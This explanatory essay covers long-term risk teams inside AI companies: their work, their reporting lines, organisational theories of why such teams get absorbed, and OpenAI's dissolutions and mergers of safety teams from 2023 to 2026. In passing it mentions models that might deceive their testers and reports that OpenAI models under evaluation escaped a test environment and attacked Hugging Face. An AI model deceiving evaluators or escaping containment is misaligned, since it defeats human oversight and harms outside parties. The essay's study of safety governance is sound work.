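# Long-term risk teams inside AI companies: where they sit and why they get absorbed

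## What long-term risk teams do and where they can sit in an AI company

A long-term risk team is a group inside an AI company that works mainly on harm from future or more capable models rather than faults in current products. Such teams exist mostly at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff study, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would deceive the people testing it, and what the company should do if so. The best known was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023 and dissolved in 2024.

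Companies have a reason to fund this work before anything goes wrong. Aviation and nuclear power developed much of their safety practice by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues that this approach may not work for AI, because some harms could be irreversible or global and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

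### Four kinds of work

Alignment research is research into making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It looks the most like ordinary science. It needs compute, meaning the specialised chips that companies use to train and study models, and time on those chips. Much of it aims to create tools that don't exist yet. Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer needs positive evidence that the model won't cause it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) noted that, as of early 2025, no method gave strong guarantees of this for large language models.

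Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, giving it extra training and software tools where a real attacker would have them. Companies use the results to apply their safety frameworks, which are published if-then rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, must reach a stated level of security or pause development until it can.

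Teams do forecasting and policy preparation to have those safeguards ready in time. Performance rises fairly predictably with data and compute, so a developer can estimate before training starts which thresholds a planned model will probably cross. An early estimate helps because strong protection against model theft takes a long time to build. Campos and colleagues want most of the risk work done at the planning stage, partly because it is not yet under pressure from a release deadline. Companies' written commitments to this kind of work are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

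Oversight of release decisions differs from the other work in that it uses knowledge rather than producing it. Someone reads a model's test results and planned safeguards, then either advises on whether to release it or makes the decision. Under the OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the company's leadership.

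One team may do several of these jobs. All of them differ from product safety, which deals with harms that current users can encounter, such as abuse, bad advice or privacy leaks. Product safety teams get complaints from customers and have launch deadlines, and their managers can count wrong answers and show the number falling. A long-term risk team may spend a year on a model that does not exist, and if its work succeeds, something doesn't happen. The boundary between the two kinds of work moves. In 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Until then, such an escape had counted as a long-term risk.

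### Where a team can sit

Much of what a risk team can do depends on its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its goals, budget and pay. The table shows the usual arrangement for each of six positions, though a charter or a determined executive can change any of them.

| Position | Who sets the budget | Who sees unreleased models | Who can object to a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team under the chief executive | The chief executive | The team, if the chief executive makes the researchers share | The team's head, directly to the chief executive |
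| Unit inside research | The head of research | The unit, often from early in training | The unit's head, to the executive who also answers for the model |
| Staff spread through product teams | Each product's manager | The specialists on that product | Each specialist, to a manager with a launch date |
| Compliance or policy office | The chief legal or compliance officer | Often nobody; the office works from reports | The office's head, with most force where a law is at stake |
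| Board committee | The board | Nobody directly; directors read what executives send | The committee, which may be able to overrule executives |
| Outside body | The company that hires it, or a trust or government | Testers, for the versions and days the company allows | Evaluators by advice; a trust or regulator may have legal powers |

Separation means placing a risk team outside the line of managers responsible for models and revenue. The clearest example is a separate team under the chief executive. Its weakness is that it depends on one person's goodwill. In 2025, Anthropic's framework gave a related role to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. Even after a close reading, Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or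 to challenge them.

Integration places risk staff inside the research or product teams whose work they assess. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) described the departing safety head's replacement as an executive in charge of both. A biosecurity specialist who sits with the engineers sees problems early and can help fix them, while a central team can become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web put it. The drawback of integration is that a single manager who wants both safety and speed may have to decide disagreements between them.

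A compliance or policy office can rely on legal requirements, but it usually works at some distance from the models. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adds that the risk teams at big technology companies mostly deal with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity, and have seldom made harm to society their main concern.

Board committees have authority that the other internal positions lack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives might tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

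Outside bodies vary widely in how much power they have over AI companies. Frontier developers commission tests from METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that evaluate models for dangerous autonomy, deception and hacking ability. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a commitment to let such evaluators report without interference. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, has much more power because it elects a majority of the board. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. That form affects what directors may consider, but it does not require them to put a risk team in any particular place or spend a set amount on it.

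### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide these roles into "three lines of defence". People in the first line build and sell the product and are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line helps the first manage those risks, and monitors and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two, and reports to the board. Schuett worked out who would fill each line at an AI company.

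Suppose a developer wants to start selling access to a new model in six weeks. The research lead who built the model is the first line and is responsible for its risk. Tests during training put the model's hacking ability just below the threshold at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards, so the lead adds some filters and proposes to launch. A second-line risk team under a chief risk officer then asks whether the testers gave the model the tools that a real attacker would have. It reruns some of the tests and concludes that the model is over the threshold. The team can't cancel the launch itself, but it can tell the executives who can, and the chief risk officer can also go to the board's risk committee.

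Internal audit checks whether everyone followed the framework in substance or only as a formality, and takes no view on whether to launch. Its staff sit in on meetings, interview the testers and read the records, then tell the board how far to trust the information it has received. Schuett's example of such a message is "their method for evaluating risks is flawed". Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits yearly might launch three models between audits.

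Long-term risk teams fit this scheme badly. A team that invents a safety technique is doing first-line work, and if it also decides whether the technique is good enough, it is judging its own work. How much that matters is disputed. Campos and colleagues argue that the people who advise on risk must be separate from the managers who decide, or short-term pressures such as deadlines will take priority. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the best-known version of the scheme, is less strict. Its 2020 revision, explained in *The Three Lines Model*, lets companies blend first- and second-line roles however they like and requires only that internal audit stay independent of management.

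So a company that folds its risk team into research can claim support from the IIA, provided it has the independent audit. Few frontier developers could show one in 2025. Seven of the twelve frameworks, OpenAI's and Meta's among them, scored zero for internal audit in the count by Stelling and colleagues. (They scored published documents, so a company may have had more than it wrote down.)

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk, although it is widely used. In a 2015 survey across 166 countries, three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the scheme said that their organisation followed it. Critics say that it is costly and bureaucratic, and that second-line staff see only what the first line chooses to show them.

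### Absorption

A team is absorbed when it loses its separate mandate, leader or budget, even if its members stay and keep working on risk. The term does not imply that the change is for the worse. Absorption takes four forms.

A company can dissolve the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, or divide its work among other teams. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI divided up the work of Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, with separate owners for biology and cyber. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but The Next Web interpreted the change as leaving no single team with an overview of all the risks. OpenAI disputes the account, saying that it has not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders for each area all report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for each area,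 but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Under the definition used here, that depends on whether Preparedness kept its own mandate, leader and budget.

A company can also give a team a narrower task. Something similar happened to Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, who stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. That work is narrower than covering all catastrophic risk, though arguably harder.

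A company can also keep the team in name but take away its resources or authority. This form is the hardest to see from outside because the web page and job titles remain. Campos and colleagues warn that risk processes can become "purely performative" if no independent group checks them.

### Six measures of forward-looking capacity

A reorganisation does damage if it reduces a company's forward-looking capacity, which is its ability to find a future risk, study it and change its plans because of it. An organisation chart isn't enough to judge this, but six things can help.

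People and compute are the easiest to count, at least in principle. The useful figures are how many staff have long-term risk as their main task and how much compute they receive, which may be less than the company promised. Regulators have begun to ask about resources too. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation and to giving those people "appropriate resources", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, has headings for both responsibility and resources.

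Risk teams can have different degrees of access to models. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four layers of information that an auditor might see, which also apply to risk teams: policies and organisation charts; internal reports; staff interviews and incident records; and the evaluations, logs and code themselves. A team that sees only the reports has to trust whoever wrote them. The timing of access also matters, because a model can do harm inside the company or be stolen before launch.

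Written rules most easily mislead readers about who has the power to delay. Ten of the twelve companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored 50% or more for setting out how they make go or no-go decisions. This was the best result in that part of the assessment, but it was often unclear who held a veto. OpenAI's framework had the strongest advisory group of the twelve, but a clause let the leadership decide without it.

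Freedom to speak means being able to raise warnings inside and outside the company. In 2025, Anthropic's framework included promises to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation.

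Continuity of leadership is the simplest of the six and easy to overlook. Research on risks that lie years ahead needs a leader who stays long enough to hire people, argue for compute and remember what the company has already promised. Scandinaro came to OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 and, according to The Next Web, ran Preparedness for about five months.

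## Why theory expects companies to absorb such teams

Four theories of organisations, none of them about AI, give reasons to expect a company to absorb a long-term risk team even when its executives sincerely want to keep it. The proposed causes are how companies learn, pay people and save money day to day, and what outsiders expect to see on the organisation chart.

### Learning favours work with quick results

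*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) divides an organisation's work into two kinds. Exploitation means refining and using what the organisation already knows how to do. Exploration means looking for something new through experiment, risk-taking and play. Every organisation needs some of both, and the two compete for the same money and people.

Returns from exploration are less certain than returns from exploitation, arrive later and often appear far from the people who did the work. A company that improves its chatbot knows within weeks whether customers like the change. It also gets better at improving chatbots, which makes the next round more rewarding. An exploratory project may give no signal for years. A company that moves resources towards whatever has worked will therefore drift into exploitation, even if no one decides against exploration.

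A long-term risk team is a form of exploration, but most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to people outside the company, whereas a new product that takes five years to develop at least earns the company money. On March's account, the team's share of staff and compute should fall gradually, even in good years, because success makes product work still more attractive.

Competition between AI companies could protect exploration in general without making risk teams any less exposed. March modelled organisations competing for first place, with each one's performance a random draw. Against a single rival, only the average matters. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because it takes an exceptional result to win. Frontier developers in a crowded race should therefore favour uncertain research that makes very good outcomes more likely. Risk work mostly makes very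 bad outcomes less likely, which helps a company avoid finishing last but does little to help it finish first.

### One job, two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. One of their examples is a schoolteacher, whose students' basic skills can be tested fairly well but whose students' curiosity can't be measured. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on curiosity. The economists assume that a worker divides a single stock of attention among all tasks, so when one task is rewarded, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others.

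This leads to their first proposition, that if an essential part of a job can't be measured, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the part that can. Employees will still put in some effort for a fixed wage, because people enjoy working up to a point and will direct that effort where the employer asks.

A small case shows how sharp the effect can be. An AI researcher divides effort between product work, t1, and risk work, t2. Let b be the reward for each unit of product work, such as a bonus or a promotion after a launch. Let a be the motive for risk work, which is mostly conscience and curiosity because nobody can measure the output. The researcher maximises

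b·t1 + a·t2 − (t1 + t2)²/2

The last term is the cost of effort, which rises at an increasing rate as total effort grows. An extra unit of effort costs the same on either task, so the researcher puts all effort into the one with the larger reward. The researcher does b units of product work and no risk work if b is larger than a, and a units of risk work and no product work if a is larger.

Suppose a, how much the researcher cares about risk work, is 3 and b, the reward for product work, is 2, so the researcher puts three units of effort into risk work. The company then introduces a launch bonus that raises b to 4. The researcher switches to four units of product work and does no risk work, despite caring about risk as much as before. Total effort has risen from three units to four, so a manager who looks only at the total will see an employee working harder.

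The all-or-nothing result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes. A milder version replaces the cost with t1²/2 + t2²/2 + c·t1·t2, where c lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much one task interferes with the other. When the researcher does some of both, risk work comes to (a − c·b)/(1 − c²). With c at 0.5, the same bonus cuts risk work by half, from about 2.7 units to 1.3. With c at −0.5, the bonus increases risk work from about 5.3 units to 6.7. A negative c means that product work makes risk work easier, perhaps because it teaches the researcher how the newest models behave. Much of the argument about separation and integration is about whether product work makes risk work harder or easier.

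If c is positive, an employer can reduce b or split the job. Reducing b is hard in a company where launches advance careers and staff own shares. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical workers should give one all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all the easiest, and offer strong rewards only to the second. This is the clearest theoretical argument for giving risk work to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches. A risk team with its own office still has the same problem as the researcher above if its leader gets a launch bonus.

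### What a month of compute is worth

Splitting the job helps an employer who wants the unmeasured task done, but it doesn't determine whether a company wants it done, or how much. An example with invented numbers may help explain that.

Suppose an AI developer has one month free on a computing cluster. Using the month for product work would earn it $10 million. If it gives the month to the risk team instead, the research will cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm five years from now by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million to society, ten times as much as the product work.

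The research is worth less to the company, which would bear only 5% of the harm because a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that. This reduces the value of the research to $5 million. The company also discounts future money at 20% a year, which over five years means dividing by about 2.5, leaving about $2 million. Product work is therefore worth about five times as much to the company.

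More patient executives wouldn't change the decision. With no discounting at all, the research is worth $5 million to the company, still half of what the product work earns. If the company had to bear the whole harm, the research would be worth about $40 million even at a 20% discount rate. The break-even point at that rate is a share of about 25%. On these numbers, liability and regulation matter more than whether the people in charge are far-sighted. (The example is generous to risk work in one respect, since nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points and a sceptical finance director might put it at zero.)

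Some risk research also improves products. Suppose the month's work produces a method that makes models follow instructions better and brings in $9 million. The research is then worth $11 million to the company, so it gets the cluster. A company in this position would keep the parts of its risk programme that help with current products and drop the rest, and the programme could still look healthy from outside.

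### Drift towards the boundary

None of this explains why people inside the company, some of whom care a great deal about risk, would fail to notice what was happening. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers an explanation based on decades of research on industrial accidents. He describes work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, intolerable workload and unsafe work. Staff constantly try small changes in how they do things. Pressure from managers to avoid financial failure and their own wish to avoid exhaustion both tend to move them towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest to see.

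His main example is the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made decisions that saved money or time in their own department, but nobody could see the combined effect. Extra layers of protection can hide the problem. When one layer fails, nothing visible happens while the others hold, so under steady cost pressure all of them are likely to decay.

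The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. Evaluators might shorten their tests by a few days because they expect the filters to catch whatever they miss, while the filter team accepts a higher error rate because the evaluations found nothing serious. A long-term risk team is another layer of protection. If it loses a third of its compute, the next two launches still go ahead as usual. Rasmussen's account therefore suggests that a team will lose resources in small steps, each with a decent reason, and that the company will formally dissolve it only after most of those resources are gone.

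Safety campaigns can hold back the drift only while somebody keeps up the pressure. The same is probably true of an executive who champions a risk team. Rasmussen had more faith in making the boundary explicit and giving people practice working near it. Safety frameworks try to make the boundary explicit with capability thresholds, though the tests behind a threshold limit how clearly people can see it.

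### Structures kept for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out to explain why organisations are full of departments and procedures that have little to do with how the work gets done. They argued that investors, courts, professions and the public regard certain structures as proper, and that an organisation with those structures gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures work. They list safety departments among the units that organisations value by outside standards, even when nobody can measure what those units contribute.

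These structures often conflict with efficiency. Organisations deal with the conflict by "decoupling": they keep the structure on the chart but do the real work separately from it. They also avoid looking too closely at results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Thirty-five years later, Kaplan and Mikes (2012) still complained in *Managing Risks* that companies spend heavily on risk management and too often treat it as a matter of compliance.

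This theory's prediction differs from March's. As long as outsiders care about AI risk, a company has good reason to keep a risk team, so the team should survive in name but have little effect on decisions. An open dissolution is harder to explain. Either outsiders have stopped rewarding the team, or some other structure, such as a published framework or a board committee, now satisfies them. Because the theory can fit almost any history after the fact, it needs a specific test. A good test is whether anybody in the company tracks what happened to the team's recommendations, since a company that keeps the team for show would rather not know.

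Even so, a team created for appearances may be useful. Meyer and Rowan observe that a unit gains power inside an organisation when it does well by outside standards. A risk team that regulators and journalists respect may gain influence that nobody meant it to have.

### The case for integration

So far absorption has looked like something that goes wrong. There is a serious argument that it often puts something right.

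Woods (2006), in *How to design a safety organization*, describes the trouble with separate safety offices as "cold water and an empty gun". Congressional staff had asked him how NASA should redesign its safety office after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Such an office raises questions that stop work (the cold water) but has little to offer when engineers ask for help that respects their deadlines (the empty gun). Managers then start to leave it out of real decisions, and its staff spend their time compiling statistics that nobody needs. The less the office knows about the work, the less useful its warnings become, and the more reason managers have to ignore them.

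Separate teams also lose engineering skill. Methods for training frontier models change quickly, and researchers who don't work on them will soon be studying outdated problems. Integrated researchers keep up because they use the same code as everyone else.

A deeper objection is that the job may be impossible to split. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a factory can't always separate the task of producing a lot from the task of producing it well, because a worker on the line can always trade attention to detail for speed. Safety may be just as hard to separate from the work of building a model. If a model's behaviour comes mostly from how it was trained, whoever chooses the training data is already doing safety work, well or badly. A separate risk team can't do that work for them, and having one may lead them to think someone else is handling it.

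Rasmussen goes further and calls the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete. He had noticed regulators moving from detailed rules to general goals, such as a workplace free of recognised hazards. Only people who know the work can decide what such a goal requires. Safety then becomes one of several criteria in ordinary decisions, and the safety organisation merges with the line managers who make those decisions.

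This is a strong case, but Rasmussen attached conditions to it. Companies have to document how they carry out the goals, and regulators have to check this. Managers have to understand the hazards and be willing to spend money on defences. He also distinguished frequent, small accidents, which companies can manage by counting them and seeing whether the number falls, from accidents like a nuclear meltdown, for which there is no useful record of past cases. To prevent a meltdown, a plant has to rely on predictions and on several independent defences, each of which its staff can check. The argument for integration is therefore most convincing for harms that give quick feedback, as those in product safety usually do, and weaker for harms without a useful record, which are the main reason long-term risk teams exist.

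A second limit comes from March, who built a simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Each of the 50 members has beliefs about a reality with 30 features, and a "code" represents the organisation's shared beliefs about it. In each round, members take on beliefs from the code, and the code takes on beliefs from members whose beliefs are more accurate. Eventually everyone agrees, though often on false beliefs. The organisation's beliefs end up most accurate when the code changes quickly and members adopt it slowly. If members conform too fast, they lose what they knew before anyone else has learned it.

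Slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, but fast learners get most of the benefit, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly. In a version of the model where reality keeps changing, an organisation whose members never change eventually does no better than chance. An organisation with a steady trickle of newcomers stays reasonably well informed, even though newcomers know less on average than the people they replace.

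This toy model is too simple to use for setting staffing levels, but it describes a real danger for embedded risk staff. They share their colleagues' deadlines and vocabulary, so they will tend to learn the code fast. A specialist who has come to see a launch just as the product team does is no longer much of a check on that team. Rotating people in from outside might help.

### Separate units joined at the top

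Many proposals try to combine the two arrangements. According to the Management And Accounting Web, Kaplan and Mikes described three approaches to the risks in a company's strategy: independent experts, facilitators and experts embedded in the business. The best-known compromise comes from research on new products. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries and compared four ways of organising the attempts.

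| How the company organised the project | Projects | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team, inside the company but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit without support from senior management | 4 | None |
| Independent unit whose head belongs to the senior team | 15 | Over 90% |

*USA Today* tried two of these designs in turn. In 1995 it set up its website as an independent unit on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. Other executives saw the unit as a competitor and had no reason to share resources with it, so it ran short of cash and began to lose people. The unit's head wanted to leave the newspaper. The publisher, Tom Curley, then kept the staff and working culture separate but made the heads of the newspaper, website and television operations meet every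 day. He also dismissed 40% of his executive team. The website became profitable enough to help the company through the collapse of internet advertising.

For a long-term risk team, the equivalent would be its own staff, budget and compute, with a head who sits in executive meetings next to the head of research. Woods adds details that suit risk work better. He says the office's money and leadership should come from outside the normal chain of command. The office should also have a part in some everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting exceptions to them and judging whether a project is ready. It also needs money for fixing other teams' problems. Woods admits that independence and involvement are in tension, and that the plan requires leaders to pay for a group whose job is to question them.

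O'Reilly and Tushman's evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Nobody assigned the designs at random. By definition, the winning design includes senior support and one of the losing designs lacks it, so the comparison may mostly show that projects do better with senior support. The projects that changed design are stronger evidence. Seven of the eight that moved to the winning design improved substantially, and two of the three that abandoned it got substantially worse. But all 35 projects were meant to produce something of commercial value, and a risk team may never do so.

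Their advice on pay is also wrong for risk teams. Curley replaced each executive's separate targets with a shared bonus for growth across all three media, which gave the newspaper's managers a reason to help the website. Giving the head of a risk team the same bonus would raise b in the two-task case and bring back the problem that separation was supposed to solve. A company copying this design for risk work should probably connect the units through meetings, information and access to models, but keep their pay separate.

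### Telling the explanations apart

The disappearance of a risk team is weak evidence of commercial pressure by itself. Companies reorganise all the time, founders fall out, and sometimes a merger really is an improvement. More than one explanation can be true at once, since founders may fall out over commercial pressure. March and Rasmussen both describe slow erosion, so figures from a year or two after a change are more informative than figures from the following month. The explanations lead to different predictions:

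- If commercial pressure is the main cause, changes should cluster around launches, fundraising and advances by competitors. The team's compute should shrink before its place on the organisation chart changes. Work that also helps current products should survive, while work on distant harms should go.
- If it is ordinary reorganisation, product and research teams should merge and split about as often as risk teams do. The risk team's budget and its power to object should come through more or less intact, and the company should replace a departing leader quickly.
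- If founder disagreement is the cause, the break should follow a personal conflict or departure rather than the launch calendar. People close to the departing leader should leave too, and risk teams that had little to do with that leader should carry on as before. The company may later rebuild much the same team under someone it trusts.
- If integration brings real gains, the number of people and the amount of compute devoted to long-term risk should hold steady or grow after the merger. Staff should find dangerous capabilities earlier in training, and their findings should change or delay launches at least as often as they used to.

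## The record at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record of starting and ending long-term risk teams, so it is a good test of these predictions. It has had four such teams since 2023: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The first three teams no longer exist, and OpenAI denies that it has also closed Preparedness.

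| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | Not known | September 2024 | By December 2023 |
| Task | Learn how to align AI that is smarter than humans | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Assess and limit catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models |
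| Leader | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Miles Brundage | Joshua Achiam | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro |
| Reporting line | Not known in full; Sutskever was also chief scientist | Not known; Brundage advised executives and the board | Not known; the chief executive announced the team | By August 2026, a lead for each subject, under the head of safety |
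| Size | About 25 at the end | Not known | Seven at the end | Not known |
| End | May 2024 | October 2024 | Early 2026 | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| What happened to members | Moved into the wider research group | Moved to several other teams | Moved to several other teams | Apparently all stayed, in existing teams |
| OpenAI's explanation | Alignment researchers should not work apart from other researchers | None in the farewell message to staff | Confirmed that members had new roles | Closer integration of safety, research and model development |

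### One safety division becomes three

In July 2023 Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Preparedness would assess the risks of new models, and Superalignment would work on AI more intelligent than people. The split was roughly by time, with one team each for models already on sale, models about to arrive, and models not yet built.

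Superalignment was already a few months old by then. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Sutskever, described its plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute the company had secured so far.

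Leike had led an earlier alignment team, and most of its members moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). They had been training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and working towards models that could do alignment research themselves. The new team added a co-founder, a deadline and the promise of compute to this existing programme.

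The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and never returned to the office after Altman was reinstated. His departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

OpenAI said it had moved these researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not be cut off from it. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separation might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set two groups of researchers against each other. But The Information's reporter also saw reasons for scepticism, since the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

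Later departures cast some doubt on the claim that the work simply carried on, though they don't settle the argument. John Schulman, another co-founder, was leading alignment work when he left for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after Leike. According to Fortune (2024), he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, and was confident his old teams would thrive. Later that month Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. That is one person's estimate, and people may have left for reasons unrelated to the merger. Still, the research group that took in the Superalignment staff had again lost its senior alignment leader within a few months.

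### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, first as a policy researcher, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. When he resigned in October 2024, the company broke up his team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* printed his farewell message to colleagues in full. According to the message, the economic research group, until recently part of AGI Readiness, moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other teams took the remaining staff, and Brundage was helping Achiam transfer some projects to Mission Alignment. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going.

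Brundage said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and work independently, but he did not explain why OpenAI was closing the team when it could have appointed another adviser. OpenAI kept the economic research together under an executive who had an obvious use for it. It did not publicly name anyone to take over the team's less marketable job of telling executives and the board where the company was unprepared.

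Altman had announced Mission Alignment four weeks earlier, on 25 September 2024, the same day that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior researchers announced they were leaving. Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's more ambitious description of keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team's seven members could promote a mission, but they could hardly have kept AI systems safe and aligned by themselves.

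The team seems closer to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment, which Gizmodo took to be its predecessor. AGI Readiness was handing over projects and, like the team, had a small staff concerned with the company as a whole. Superalignment had been a technical research programme with a large claim on compute.

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, moved all seven staff to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". One reading, based on Meyer and Rowan's theory of structures kept for show, is that the new title kept long-range thinking visible on the organisation chart after the team had gone. That may be unfair, because little is public about what Achiam did in the job. He left about five months later, after nine years at the company.

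### Preparedness and its heads

The Preparedness team lasted longer than the others. Mądry, a professor at MIT, was leading it by December 2023. The first version of its framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning without a public announcement. A former senior employee found this particularly alarming and, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, thought Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. The Preparedness team survived. Quiñonero Candela became its head, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began managing its daily work. Obsolete had earlier written that a different team took over Mądry's safety duties and that they became a lower priority.

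Quiñonero Candela stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He said he wanted to go back to building things after years as a manager. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently reorganised its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership, now handled all governance, and several teams shared the rest of the preparedness work, including evaluations and safeguards. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had a one-year term because OpenAI wanted to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

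Agarwal had been leading the advisory group for about two months, while Quiñonero Candela had changed jobs about three weeks before announcing it. Part of the authority over risk decisions had therefore probably moved before Quiñonero Candela left as head of Preparedness. If so, his departure can't have caused that part of the change, although both may have had the same cause.

By April 2025, Preparedness had no publicly known head and its work was spread across several teams, which already looks like absorption. OpenAI partly reversed this in February 2026 by hiring Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead and rebuild Preparedness. It closed Mission Alignment, another risk team, at about the same time, so the overall record suggests something other than a steady decline.

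### The merger of July 2026

A larger reorganisation followed in the second week of July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen gave two reasons in the memo, which Zeff reported for Wired: OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", and the shorter time between releases had made safety work harder to coordinate.

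Mark Chen told Wired that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument is reasonable, because if the time between training a model and launching it shrinks from months to weeks, a separate team may finish its assessment only after the main choices are fixed.

But OpenAI largely chose the faster pace that the memo takes as given. It could have responded to a shortage of testing time by releasing models less often, but it left the release schedule alone and changed the reporting lines. The official reason is therefore hard to use as evidence, because it fits two of the rival explanations. Integration may have been a real improvement, and OpenAI may still have needed it because of commercial speed.

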